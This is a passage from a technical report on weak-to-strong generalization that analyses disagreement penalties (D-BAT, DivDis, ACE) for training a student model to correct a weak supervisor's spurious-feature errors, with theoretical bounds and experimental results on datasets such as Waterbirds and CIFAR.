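A developer can always satisfy the condition for anchored ACE by setting the minimum low enough, but a very low minimum puts little pressure on the student to change.

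Daniels and colleagues point out that being proper is also a weak guarantee. It ensures that no other student has a lower loss than the correct one, but many others can have the same loss. Ordinary training without any penalty is proper for complete spurious correlations, because every model that fits the labels has the same loss. With anchored ACE and a 20% minimum, the bird and the tint give the same loss.

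A loss that is not proper can still lead to the right answers. Properness requires the correct models to be fully confident, so a loss can fail to be proper just because it is lower for a less confident student that still answers every question correctly. D-BAT's theorem gives a simple setting where this happens.

### D-BAT's worst-case argument

Pagliardini and colleagues justify disagreement as a precaution against the worst case. They consider all the models that fit the labels as well as possible, and assume that at least one of these also gives the right answers on the unlabelled inputs. The developer doesn't know which one it is. But the anchor's error cannot be greater than its disagreement with whichever of these models is furthest from it:

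anchor's error ≤ largest disagreement between the anchor and any model that fits the labels

D-BAT tries to find that furthest model when it trains its second model. In the paper, the anchor is another ensemble member, but the inequality holds for any fixed anchor, including a weak supervisor.

In the three-feature example, the tint-based student disagrees with the supervisor on 50% of photographs, while the supervisor's true error is 20%. The inequality holds, but it only limits how wrong the supervisor could be. It does not imply that the model that disagrees with the supervisor most is more accurate.

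Pagliardini and colleagues also want to spread the ensemble out, so that some member is close to the correct model. By this criterion the tint is a better second member than the bird. If the ensemble uses the background and the tint, the bird-based model differs from its nearest member on 20% of photographs. If the ensemble uses the background and the bird, the tint-based model differs from each member on 50%. Choosing the tint is sensible for someone who doesn't know which feature is right, but the most accurate member of the background-and-tint ensemble is still the one that copies the supervisor.

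The argument also requires the correct model to fit the labels as well as any other model. This is true of trusted labels on easy photographs, but usually false when the supervisor labels photographs from the same source as the unlabelled ones. With enough such labels, only a copy of the supervisor fits them perfectly, so the largest possible disagreement is zero. The inequality would then imply that the supervisor never makes a mistake.

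Pagliardini and colleagues prove a more specific result for a world with just two features, each with two values. In the bird example, this gives four kinds of photograph. The labelled ones show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and the unlabelled ones show the two mismatched combinations in equal numbers. If the first model uses the background, the second must learn to use the bird, because following the labels on the matched photographs and contradicting the first model on the mismatched ones gives the same answers as classifying by the bird.

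The proof covers a mix rate of 100%, but in this small world the conclusion can also hold at lower rates. If 80% of the unlabelled photographs are matched, the labels and the penalty pull the student in opposite directions on those photographs, while only the penalty acts on the mismatched ones. As long as the penalty is weak enough for the labels to outweigh it on the matched photographs, the student still answers by the bird, although with less confidence. D-BAT then finds the right feature even though it isn't proper here.

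This conclusion holds only if the students can express intermediate probabilities. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) analyses a two-dimensional setting in which a fixed first model uses the spurious feature. D-BAT's penalty becomes infinite if the second model agrees with the first on even one unlabelled example. When the two features conflict on half of the unlabelled data, D-BAT's second model becomes the exact opposite of the first at any penalty strength, even though it then gets the labels wrong. A version of DivDis with a fixed first model finds the intended feature in this setting, but only when the unlabelled data are balanced.

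Adding the tint breaks the two-feature result even for a student with intermediate probabilities. Labels now determine the answer only when the bird, background and tint all match. On all other photographs, the penalty trains the student to contradict the supervisor. A flexible enough student learns a compound rule that follows the background when all three features match and contradicts it otherwise. In the example, this student disagrees with the supervisor on 60% of the photographs. It corrects all of the supervisor's mistakes, which are 20% of the total, but makes new mistakes on another 40%, so its accuracy is 60%. A student limited to a single feature would use the tint instead and be 50% accurate. Both students are less accurate than the supervisor, which is right on 80% of the photographs.

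### Why more misfit need not mean more gain

Another line of theory seems at first to recommend disagreement directly. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students trained on a fixed weak supervisor's labels, without an agreement penalty. They call the remaining difference between the student and the supervisor the *misfit*, and prove that

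student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

So the student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit. It is tempting to conclude that a developer should increase the misfit.

The theorem covers tasks where models predict a number, and it measures both error and misfit by the average squared difference. It has three conditions. The student must be able to represent the correct answers exactly. The set of functions it can learn must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex if the developer trains only a final linear layer. The student must also have *minimised* the misfit, by matching the supervisor as closely as it can.

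The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. It treats each model as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. The trained student is the point in its set closest to the supervisor. Because the set is convex, a small step from the student towards the correct answers stays in the set, so it cannot end closer to the supervisor. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct answers therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance between the supervisor and the correct answers is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

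In algebra, for any student at all,

supervisor's error = student's error + misfit + 2 × average of (correct − student)(student − supervisor)

When the student minimises the misfit, the last term cannot be negative. An agreement penalty moves the student away from that minimum, so the term can then have either sign.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the student can learn only functions on a straight line, and that the correct answers are at position 0 on it. The supervisor is level with position 3 but 4 units off the line, so its error is 3² + 4² = 25. Ordinary training puts the student at position 3. A penalty then moves it two units in one direction or the other:

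| Student's position | Misfit | Student's error | Gain over the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (ordinary training) | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| 1 (moved towards the correct answers) | 20 | 1 | 24 |
| 5 (moved away from them) | 20 | 25 | 0 |

The misfit rises from 16 to 20 in both cases, but one student becomes nearly perfect while the other loses its whole advantage. A penalty that depends only on the distance from the supervisor is therefore the same in both directions.

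In ordinary training, misfit corresponds to Li and Cai's *u*, the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent. In this example, that part is 16 units, and the student copies the other 9. A student that could represent the supervisor exactly would have no misfit and would not improve on the supervisor.

The theorem does not apply to yes-or-no classifiers, because the average of two of them is not usually another yes-or-no classifier. If every prediction is 0 or 1, the average squared difference is the share of predictions that differ, so the misfit is *d* and, by the accuracy formula at the start of this section, the gain is *d*(2*q* − 1). For the gain to be at least as large as a positive misfit, as the theorem concludes, *q* would have to be 1, meaning that every disagreement was a correction.

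Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classifiers that output probabilities. They measure the gain by cross-entropy and the misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence depends on which set comes first, and they put the student's probabilities first, the reverse of the usual training loss. Because a standard classifier's outputs do not form a convex set, Mulgund and Pabbaraju train a weighted average of *k* classifiers, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a bound that does not need the convexity condition.

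The result of Mulgund and Pabbaraju still requires the student to nearly minimise the misfit. It also guarantees nothing about accuracy, since a student can lower its cross-entropy without changing its answers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the result on four language datasets, with GPT-2 as the supervisor and three larger models from the same family as students. Larger students had a higher misfit and a lower test loss, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, contrary to the inequality. They attribute much of the discrepancy to students that could not represent the correct answers. The misfit and the gain matched better when they used the predictions of the best student trained on true labels as the standard of correctness.

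Misfit and gain rose together in those experiments because the students differed in ability. Charikar and colleagues show that the relationship can easily reverse. In simulations with a small network supervising a larger one, the gain was almost equal to the misfit. When they swapped the two networks, the supervisor's labels were nearly correct, and the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy. The same happened without a swap when they pretrained both networks on much less data, because the larger network then learned the worse representation.

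Misfit may help a developer choose among students trained under different supervisors. The developer subtracts each student's misfit from its supervisor's error and picks the student with the lowest result. On a dataset of molecular properties, this method picked the most accurate of eight students. It also requires some trusted labels, to estimate each supervisor's error.

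## How penalty strength trades against fitting the labels

When the supervisor labels the student's training data, both parts of the loss depend on the probability *p* that the student gives to the supervisor's answer. Raising *p* improves the fit to the labels but increases the agreement penalty. The best compromise depends on the penalty strength λ and on how common each kind of input is in the labelled and unlabelled sets.

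Let L(x) be the density of an input x among the labelled inputs (roughly, how common inputs like it are), and U(x) its density among the unlabelled ones. With the penalty −log(1 − p), the input adds this much to the total loss:

−L(x) log p − λU(x) log(1 − p)

As *p* rises, the first term falls at a rate of L(x)/p and the second grows at a rate of λU(x)/(1 − p). The loss is lowest where these rates are equal, which gives

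p = L(x) / (L(x) + λU(x))

Marchant and colleagues derive the same optimum for a fixed reference model. Some values:

| How common the input is among unlabelled inputs | λ | Best probability for the supervisor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| As common as among labelled ones | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| As common as among labelled ones | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four times as common | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Four times as common | 1 | 0.2 |

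When there are two possible answers, the student contradicts the supervisor if λU(x) exceeds L(x), because *p* then falls below 0.5. The penalty has the same effect as adding λU(x)/L(x) opposite labels for each label the supervisor gave.

Trusted labels change the balance only where they contradict the supervisor, because there both parts of the loss favour the same answer. Suppose mallards in forests are equally common in the labelled and unlabelled sets, and trusted labels correct the supervisor on 30% of the labelled ones. The student then switches to "waterbird" on these photographs once λ exceeds 0.4. On photographs without such corrections it switches at 1, so with λ between 0.4 and 1 the student labels the mallards correctly and keeps the supervisor's answers on the other photographs.

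All of this assumes unlimited data and a student flexible enough to choose a separate probability for every kind of input.

### When both sets come from the same source

If the labelled and unlabelled photographs come from the same source, L(x) equals U(x) and the best *p* is 1/(1 + λ) for every photograph. The student then copies all of the supervisor's answers with reduced confidence when λ is below 1, and reverses all of them when λ is above 1. No value of λ makes it disagree only with the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, the student is 80% accurate when λ is below 1 and 20% accurate when λ is above 1.

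A less flexible student might have to use one feature throughout. Suppose it can classify by either the bird or the background, with the same confidence on every photograph, and the supervisor labels by the background. The table gives the lowest total loss for each rule.

| λ | Background rule | Bird rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.05 |
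| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

The bird rule never has the lowest loss, and above λ = 1 the best rule is the exact opposite of the background rule. But the penalty shrinks the bird rule's disadvantage, so a student that already finds birds easier to recognise than backgrounds might settle on birds at a λ somewhat below 1. It would be unsure of its answers, though. At λ = 0.5, it would minimise its loss by giving its own answer a probability of only 0.6.

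### Detecting where an input came from

The labelled and unlabelled sets can also differ. If the supervisor is wrong on 5% of the labelled photographs and 20% of the unlabelled ones, its mistakes are four times as common in the unlabelled set, and the photographs it gets right are slightly less common there. By the formula, a flexible student then contradicts the supervisor's mistakes once λ exceeds 0.25 and its correct labels only once λ exceeds 1.19, so the student is right on every photograph when λ is between those values.

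This works because the main difference between the sets is how often the supervisor is wrong. Now suppose that 5% of the labelled photographs and half of the unlabelled ones also show snow, whether or not the supervisor is right about them. The student's accuracy on the unlabelled photographs becomes:

| λ | Without the difference in snow | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 90% |
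| 0.3 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |

At λ = 0.3, the student contradicts the supervisor whenever a photograph contains snow. It satisfies both parts of the objective reasonably well by detecting which set the photograph probably came from. At λ = 1, the student's confidence in the supervisor becomes L(x)/(L(x) + U(x)), which is the probability that the photograph came from the labelled set if the two sets are the same size.

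Estimating a classifier's error on new data raises a related problem. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with a fixed classifier on inputs from that classifier's training distribution and disagree with it on new inputs. Both parts of the objective refer to the same fixed model, as they do when a supervisor provides all the labels. But here the fixed model is being evaluated, and the critic only has to show how wrong that model could plausibly be.

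Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critic to a linear classifier on features that the original network learned from labelled data alone. This makes the critic less able to learn a complicated rule for the new inputs, though it can still use snow if the features represent it. A developer could restrict a student the same way by training only a final linear layer.

Mishra and Liu (2025) found in *ODD* that the two halves compete on inputs that are common in both sets, which makes training unstable and produces critics that disagree more than necessary. To fix this, they train a separate classifier to tell the two sets apart, then multiply each new input's disagreement loss by the classifier's probability that the input belongs to the new set. The multiplier is one half for an input equally common in both sets, so at λ = 1 the best *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The loss stays the same for an input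 found only in the new set, because the multiplier is 1.

The weighting gave Mishra and Liu tighter estimates of error that remained reliable. If the student is meant to improve on its supervisor, the same weighting would explicitly train it to detect the data source. That helps if the unfamiliar photographs are the ones the supervisor gets wrong, but does harm if they are unfamiliar only because they show snow.

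### Where the penalty pushes hardest

The formula describes where training should end, but during training the penalty acts most strongly on photographs where the student confidently agrees with the supervisor, because the gradient of −log(1 − *p*) with respect to the log-odds of the supervisor's answer is *p*. The gradient from fitting the labels acts in the opposite direction and has size 1 − *p*. If a student starts as a near copy of its supervisor, with *p* at 0.99 on a photograph common to both sets, any λ above about 0.01 moves it away from the supervisor's answer.

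The photographs on which the student agrees most confidently with the supervisor include easy ones, such as mallards on lakes. Suppose the supervisor is right about 80 of 100 unlabelled photographs, and the student gives the supervisor's answers a probability of 0.99 on those 80 and 0.6 on the other 20. Then 87% of the penalty's total gradient comes from photographs that the supervisor got right. The student's doubts about the other 20 might be its best clue to the supervisor's mistakes, but they reduce the penalty's gradient on those photographs.

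Some earlier work instead minimised log *p*, which has the least effect where the student confidently agrees, because its gradient is 1 − p. But log *p* has no lower limit, so a student can keep reducing its loss by becoming more certain about a few photographs on which it already disagrees. Rosenfeld and Garg found log *p* a poor substitute for the disagreement rate. ACE avoids this problem by using a penalty with a lower limit and applying it only to the inputs on which disagreement is already most likely.

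### Three ways to limit the penalty

Keeping λ small may not limit disagreement. No two photographs are identical, so a student that memorises individual photographs can treat each unlabelled one as an input that never appears in the labelled set. L(x) is then zero for each unlabelled photograph, and the best *p* is zero for any positive λ.

Ginsberg and colleagues trained classifiers to disagree with a fixed base model on sets of 100 photographs. Some sets came from CIFAR-10, the collection of small labelled photographs used to train the base model, and others came from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection with subtle differences. The classifiers disagreed more on the later collection, and the gap was widest after about 50 training batches. With much longer training, they disagreed on nearly all the photographs from both collections.

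Ginsberg and colleagues choose λ so that fitting the labels takes priority over disagreeing. They sum the losses over individual inputs and set λ to 1/(n + 1), where *n* is the number of unlabelled inputs. If each correct answer on a labelled input is worth 1 and each disagreement is worth λ, then disagreeing on all *n* unlabelled inputs is worth less than one correct labelled answer. When the losses are averaged instead, as elsewhere in this report, the equivalent λ is roughly one divided by the number of labelled examples, or 0.0001 for 10,000 examples. They report that λ needed no tuning.

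They also use a *tolerance*, stopping training if accuracy on held-out data from the original source falls more than five percentage points below the base model's. This requires labels only from the original source, but if the supervisor provides those labels, the measured accuracy is agreement with the supervisor. When the labelled and unlabelled photographs come from the same source, the tolerance therefore limits disagreement to about 5% of photographs. A student of an 80% accurate supervisor could then reach at most 85%, even if every disagreement were a correction. When the sources differ, the tolerance does little to limit disagreement on photographs unlike the labelled ones.

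Ginsberg and colleagues found that early disagreements tended to fall on the base model's mistakes. They trained up to ten classifiers in turn, and as the number grew, the inputs on which all of them still agreed contained a smaller share of errors. The precision of disagreement was therefore better than chance, though it may have been below the one half that a student needs to improve on its supervisor. They also trained on true labels rather than a weak supervisor's.

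*Early stopping* ends training before the student has learned to disagree on familiar inputs. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022) use it in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* to find inputs from classes missing from the training data. They start each ensemble member from a classifier trained on the correct labels, then fine-tune it on the labelled data and the unlabelled inputs, which all get the same arbitrary label. This label is different for each member, so the members learn to disagree with one another rather than with a fixed anchor.

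An unlabelled photograph from a known class resembles labelled photographs that have the correct label, so an arbitrary label on it usually conflicts with theirs, and the network learns the arbitrary label late. If the photograph is from a new class, no labelled photographs conflict with its arbitrary label, so the network learns that label early. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network if the data form separate clusters of similar size and only a limited share of each cluster has wrong labels. In practice, they train for at least one pass through the data and keep the version with the highest accuracy on held-out labelled photographs. When they trained on the digits 0 to 4 and treated 5 to 9 as new, that accuracy began to fall after seven passes.

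They also compared this with detecting the data source directly, by training a classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled inputs and stopping it early too. The area under the detection curve was:

| Data, with half the classes new | Disagreement with early stopping | Source classifier | Ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
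| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Training the student to disagree and stopping early therefore picked up something that the source classifier missed. But this explanation depends on the labels for familiar inputs being correct. If a supervisor has consistently labelled mallards in forests as landbirds, "waterbird" conflicts with the labels on similar examples, so the student will learn it late. Early stopping would then preserve the supervisor's mistakes along with its correct answers. Early stopping is better suited to trusted labels on easy photographs, because mallards in forests are then unfamiliar to the student.

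ACE limits the number of inputs the penalty covers, raising its minimum mix rate in equal steps after each pass through the data. In experiments where the anchor was another ensemble member, Daniels and colleagues compared this schedule with using the full minimum from the start. The schedule helped a lot when they set the minimum at 50% and the true mix rate was low, but only modestly when they set the minimum at 10%. Raising the minimum gradually therefore gives some protection against setting it too high.

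Selecting inputs also lets a student contradict only some of the supervisor's answers when both sets come from the same source. For example, the anchored version of ACE with a minimum of 20% averages the penalty over the selected photographs in each direction, so each one counts ten times as much as it would under a penalty on all photographs. By the formula, a λ above 0.1 is enough to make the student reverse the supervisor's answers on the selected fifth while copying the rest. Whether this helps depends on whether the student ranked the supervisor's mistakes first.

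### Setting the limits without true labels

All three limits involve choices that a developer would normally make by measuring accuracy on the unlabelled inputs, which requires true labels. Daniels and colleagues instead use the total loss on held-out data, which is the sum of the label loss on labelled inputs and the disagreement loss on unlabelled ones, with a weight of 1. For ACE, this total correlated almost perfectly with test performance. For D-BAT and DivDis, the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate.

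A developer can't use one selection rule for every kind of penalty. Choosing a version of ACE by label loss alone worked poorly, because versions that fitted the held-out labels better tended to do worse on the test. The same rule worked well for D-BAT, but choosing by total loss gave extremely poor results on the original Waterbirds images, probably because D-BAT can fit the disagreement loss too closely.

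The loss weights that Daniels and colleagues chose for D-BAT ranged from 0.01 to 0.3 across six datasets, well below what the formula would allow. If the labelled photographs show only matching birds and backgrounds, and the first model goes by background, the second should follow the labels on matching photographs as long as the weight λ is below 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the mix rate. At a mix rate of 50%, that limit is 2. A likely reason for choosing lower weights is that real networks have limited data and can memorise it, so the formula's thresholds are better treated as upper limits than as recommended settings.

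ACE also needs a minimum mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising it while the held-out loss stays low. They expected the disagreement loss to increase only once the minimum exceeded the true mix rate, because the loss is an average over the selected inputs. They tested this on four image datasets by training with many combinations of total minimum and minimum in each direction. The loss gave a very strong signal on two artificial datasets that join unrelated images, and a moderate one on Waterbirds and the celebrity portraits.

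They used that signal to choose the minimum, taking the highest value whose estimated loss was within the 20th percentile. This gave reasonable results, but they acknowledge that they chose the percentile threshold ad hoc, using oracle information (the true mix rate and the test results). The procedure is meant to work without true labels, so it has not yet been fairly tested. It also requires many training runs.

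Choosing the highest minimum disagreement rate that keeps the loss low would probably fail if the supervisor provided all the labels and the labelled and unlabelled photographs came from the same source. Every forced disagreement would then conflict with the labels on similar photographs, so the loss would rise as soon as the minimum rose above zero. For anchored ACE with a weight of 1, the formula gives a lowest possible loss of 0.24 at a minimum of 5%, 0.67 at 20% and 1.25 at 50%. The loss has no distinct change at the supervisor's true error rate, so a developer using this method would choose a minimum close to zero.

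### Using disagreement to detect a harmful shift

If new inputs resemble the old ones, it should be hard to train a classifier that fits the old labels but disagrees with the existing model on the new inputs. If it is easy, the labels probably do little to constrain how a model should treat the new inputs, and the existing model may not be reliable on them.

Ginsberg and colleagues' test for harmful shift, the Detectron, trains up to five classifiers and records the share of new inputs on which at least one disagrees with the existing model. Since some disagreement is always possible, it repeats the process 100 times on sets of unseen inputs from the original source. It reports a shift if the rate on the new inputs exceeds at least 95 of the 100 baseline rates. A second version compares the *entropy* of the combined predictions, a measure of their uncertainty.

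The table gives the share of real shifts each method detected when the developers allowed false alarms 5% of the time. The source classifier again learns to tell old inputs from new ones.

| Shift | New inputs | Disagreement rate | Entropy | Source classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 37% | 35% | 3% |
| | 50 | 83% | 92% | 4% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 10 | 97% | 97% | 11% |
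| | 50 | 96% | 100% | 59% |
| Heart-disease records from different countries | 10 | 24% | 45% | 15% |
| | 50 | 82% | 100% | 98% |

With ten new inputs, the best of the seven competing methods detected the three shifts 33%, 42% and 15% of the time. With 50, the Detectron's lead over the best competitor grew on the CIFAR photographs (92% against 74%) but shrank on the other two shifts. On the heart-disease records, the source classifier beat the disagreement rate at 50 inputs, but not entropy. Marchant and colleagues' replacement loss improved the test on those records at every sample size, raising the area under the curve from 0.913 to 0.984 at 20 inputs.

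Rosenfeld and Garg use the critic's disagreement to put a number on the possible damage:

error on new inputs ≤ error on original inputs + disagreement on new inputs − disagreement on original inputs + sampling allowance

If a model has an error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 30% of new inputs and 2% of original ones, the model's error on the new inputs should be at most 33% plus an allowance. The allowance is 3.4 percentage points with 10,000 inputs from each source and a permitted failure rate of 1%. The bound assumes that the critic's extra disagreement on new inputs is at least as large as the model's true increase in error. Rosenfeld and Garg found that it held in almost every case they tried. When Marchant and colleagues repeated the experiments with both the original loss and their own, it failed more often than permitted when the permitted failure rate was low.

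Before training any student to correct a weak supervisor, a developer could run a similar test with the supervisor as the fixed model. If students can disagree no more often on the unlabelled photographs than on fresh ones from the labelled source, the penalty will mostly conflict with the labels. A higher rate means there is room to disagree, but the cause could be mallards in forests or snow. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that their test is highly sensitive to features that differ between datasets. When they trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, the test quickly raised an alarm on photographs of people with darker skin. The developer cannot learn from such an alarm which of the supervisor's answers are wrong.

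## Controlled experiments with planted spurious features

When researchers plant a spurious feature in a dataset, they can find out which feature a student learned. One common method is to stack two small pictures into one image. In the training set, every image with a handwritten 0 at the top has a car at the bottom, and every image with a 1 has a truck. In the test set, the digit is random and the right answer depends only on the vehicle. A student that relies on the digit gets about half the test images right, while one that can recognise vehicles does better.

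All the experiments below used correct labels, so most of them resemble the case where a developer has trusted labels on easy photographs, and none resembles the harder case where the supervisor labels everything.

### Disagreeing with a finished model

D-BAT trains its second model to disagree with a finished first model, as an anchored student would be trained. In the 2022 experiments, both models had the same architecture, so the first was as capable as the second, but it relied on the wrong feature.

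Pagliardini and colleagues used three datasets with a complete spurious correlation. In one, each handwritten digit has its own colour, so every 1 is pink and every 5 is orange. The other two stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on a picture, which shows a coat or a dress in one dataset and a car or a truck in the other. Colour and handwritten digits are the easier features to learn, and models trained in the ordinary way learned only those.

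They tried two kinds of unlabelled images. Some came from the same source as the test images, with the easy feature randomised. Others showed digits from 5 to 9, other garments, or CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and other objects, none of which appeared in the test. The table gives accuracy on the test images for the better of the two models, averaged over five runs.

| Training images | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, unlabelled images of other things |
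|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

(The last figure for coloured digits comes from an easier version with only five digits, on which ordinary training reached 27.1%.)

Pushing a student away from the easy feature led it to the intended one when there were only two features to choose from, but this worked less well when the intended feature was hard to learn. Cars and trucks are difficult to tell apart in tiny pictures, and the student improved by only eight points when the unlabelled images showed frogs and cats. A student can disagree with the anchor about those images without learning to tell cars from trucks.

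In the clothing and vehicle experiments with test-like images, the digit was random, so about half the unlabelled images matched the pattern in the training set, giving a mix rate of about 50%. The 94.8% result for clothing is good evidence that D-BAT can work at a mix rate well below the 100% its guarantee requires.

The penalty sometimes had to be weak, with the best λ ranging from 1 down to 0.000001 depending on the experiment. Large networks needed smaller values than small ones. Pagliardini and colleagues attribute this to large networks' ability to find shortcuts for disagreeing on the unlabelled images. They also preferred a small λ when the unlabelled images were similar to the training images. They warn that their method fails when it is easier to tell the two sets of images apart than to learn a different feature.

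D-BAT helped less on the original Waterbirds, where the spurious correlation is incomplete. Accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.7% on test photographs with an even mix of backgrounds.

### Disagreeing with a member that is still training

Lee and colleagues train the members of DivDis together. They made the spurious correlations in existing datasets complete by removing every exception, but took their unlabelled data from the original validation sets, which include exceptions. After training, they used 16 correct labels to choose between two members.

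The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of label and spurious feature, or *worst-group accuracy*.

| Intended feature | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of bird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Whether a celebrity's mouth is slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Whether a celebrity is rated attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| How one sentence relates to another | Words such as "never" | 22.8% | 71.5% |

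DivDis had 16 labels that ordinary training did not, which could explain part of its gain. Lee and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs by training two models independently and choosing between them with the same procedure. The chosen model's worst-group accuracy was 36.0%. Training the models to disagree had produced a good one to choose, whereas the independently trained models had presumably both learned the background.

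The experiments also compared DivDis with two other ways of using extra labels. One added correctly labelled exceptions to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. DivDis did better with 4 labels than either did with 128. Choosing between two finished rules takes far fewer labels than teaching a network a new one. On stacked images of digits and vehicles, a single label was enough to choose the better member, which scored over 75%.

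These results are less informative about how a student would find one intended feature among many. Lee and colleagues ran a small test of this with images made of four pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in the training set. They checked how well the best member recognised each kind of picture on its own. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Picture | Two members | Four members | Training directly on that feature |
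|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 object | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Even though the ensemble had as many members as there were features, it barely learned the hardest feature. If the supervisor relied on the handwritten digit and the intended feature was the CIFAR-10 object, a student that stopped relying on the digit could easily learn the house number or the clothing instead of the object.

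### How often the features conflict

The DivDis experiments on birds had a mix rate of 50%, which suits the mutual-information penalty. Later experimenters varied this rate deliberately.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* includes the broadest comparison. Daniels and colleagues used six datasets with complete spurious correlations: points on a two-dimensional grid, stacked digits and clothing, stacked digits and vehicles, birds, celebrity portraits, and pairs of sentences. They tested mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and ran ACE with an assumed minimum mix rate of either 10% or 50%. ACE and DivDis trained their members jointly, while D-BAT again used a first model that was already trained.

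| Method | Where it did best | Other mix rates |
|---|---|---|
| ACE with a 10% minimum | Beat every other method at 10% | Accuracy fell as the mix rate rose |
| ACE with a 50% minimum | Beat every other method at 50% and above | Did poorly below 50% |
| DivDis | 50% | Declined on either side |
| D-BAT | 100% | Declined as the rate fell |

The scores measure how well an ensemble learned both features, averaged over the datasets and compared with ordinary training. The experimenters used true test labels to match each member to a feature, so the comparison doesn't test how a developer would choose a member.

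The low mix rates matter most for a weak supervisor. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, ACE with a 10% minimum is the only one of the four whose assumptions would hold.

D-BAT's median score was low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest this is because, in some of the datasets, neither feature was much easier to learn than the other. Ordinary training then tends to find a boundary that uses a bit of both. If the first model has partly learned to recognise birds, a second model trained to contradict it has to give up some of what it could have learned about birds.

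*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* had reported a similar pattern in 2023. The experiment used LeNet, a small image classifier, and varied how often a 0 accompanied a car in the unlabelled images. D-BAT was most accurate when digit and vehicle always conflicted, while DivDis was most accurate when they conflicted half the time. Both lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other rates of conflict. Neither changing the penalty strength nor training more members made up the loss.

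DivDis with a fixed first model also performed best at a mix rate of 50%, so this pattern seems to come from the penalty and not from whether the first model can change.

### A second look at Waterbirds

Daniels and colleagues also ran all three methods on the original Waterbirds. In one version, both members learned from bird labels. In the other, one member learned from background labels.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy with background labels |
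|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE with a 50% minimum | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% ± 2.3 | 75.6% ± 7.0 |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% ± 8.1 | 66.9% ± 3.2 |
| ACE with a 10% minimum | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% ± 12.8 | 54.3% ± 8.8 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% ± 10.2 | – |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% ± 23.4 | 50.3% ± 5.4 |

The first three result columns are for the version without background labels. ACE with a 50% minimum and DivDis have worst-group accuracies too close to distinguish given the spread, but ACE's other member learned the background much better.

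The D-BAT row is the most interesting for a student with a fixed supervisor. With background labels, D-BAT's first model is already trained and classifies by the background, and its second model learns to recognise birds from correct labels while disagreeing with the first. Apart from the source of the labels, this setup is nearly the same as the example of the supervisor that classifies birds by their background.

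The background labels raised D-BAT's average bird accuracy from 60.2% to 89.6%, and its worst-group accuracy from 33.1% to 50.3%. Daniels and colleagues think this is probably because the first model learned a "cleaner" version of the background feature, which conflicts with the bird more strongly on the unlabelled photographs. If so, a supervisor that relies consistently on one wrong feature is better to disagree with than one that mixes it with the right feature. This is a slight problem for the proposal, since a useful supervisor probably does mix them.

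Despite this improvement, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was no better than ordinary training's, although its average accuracy was about five points higher. Relying on the background does the most damage in the worst group, so the penalty did not clearly fix the problem it was meant to fix, even with a clean anchor.

D-BAT's poor result is only weak evidence against the method, because the original experiments used much more favourable settings. Pagliardini and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data with a λ of 0.0001, which they chose by accuracy on labelled photographs with an even mix of backgrounds. Daniels and colleagues allowed five passes in total, divided between the two models, and used a λ of 0.15, chosen without such labels. DivDis also did worse in the rerun. Lee and colleagues had reported a worst-group accuracy of 81.0% after tuning for average accuracy on labelled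 target photographs, and 85.6% after tuning for worst-group accuracy.

It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from tuning and how much from the rest of the training procedure. But a developer using a weak supervisor on hard tasks would have few correct labels to tune with, so the 2025 conditions are probably more realistic.

### What the student finds easy to learn

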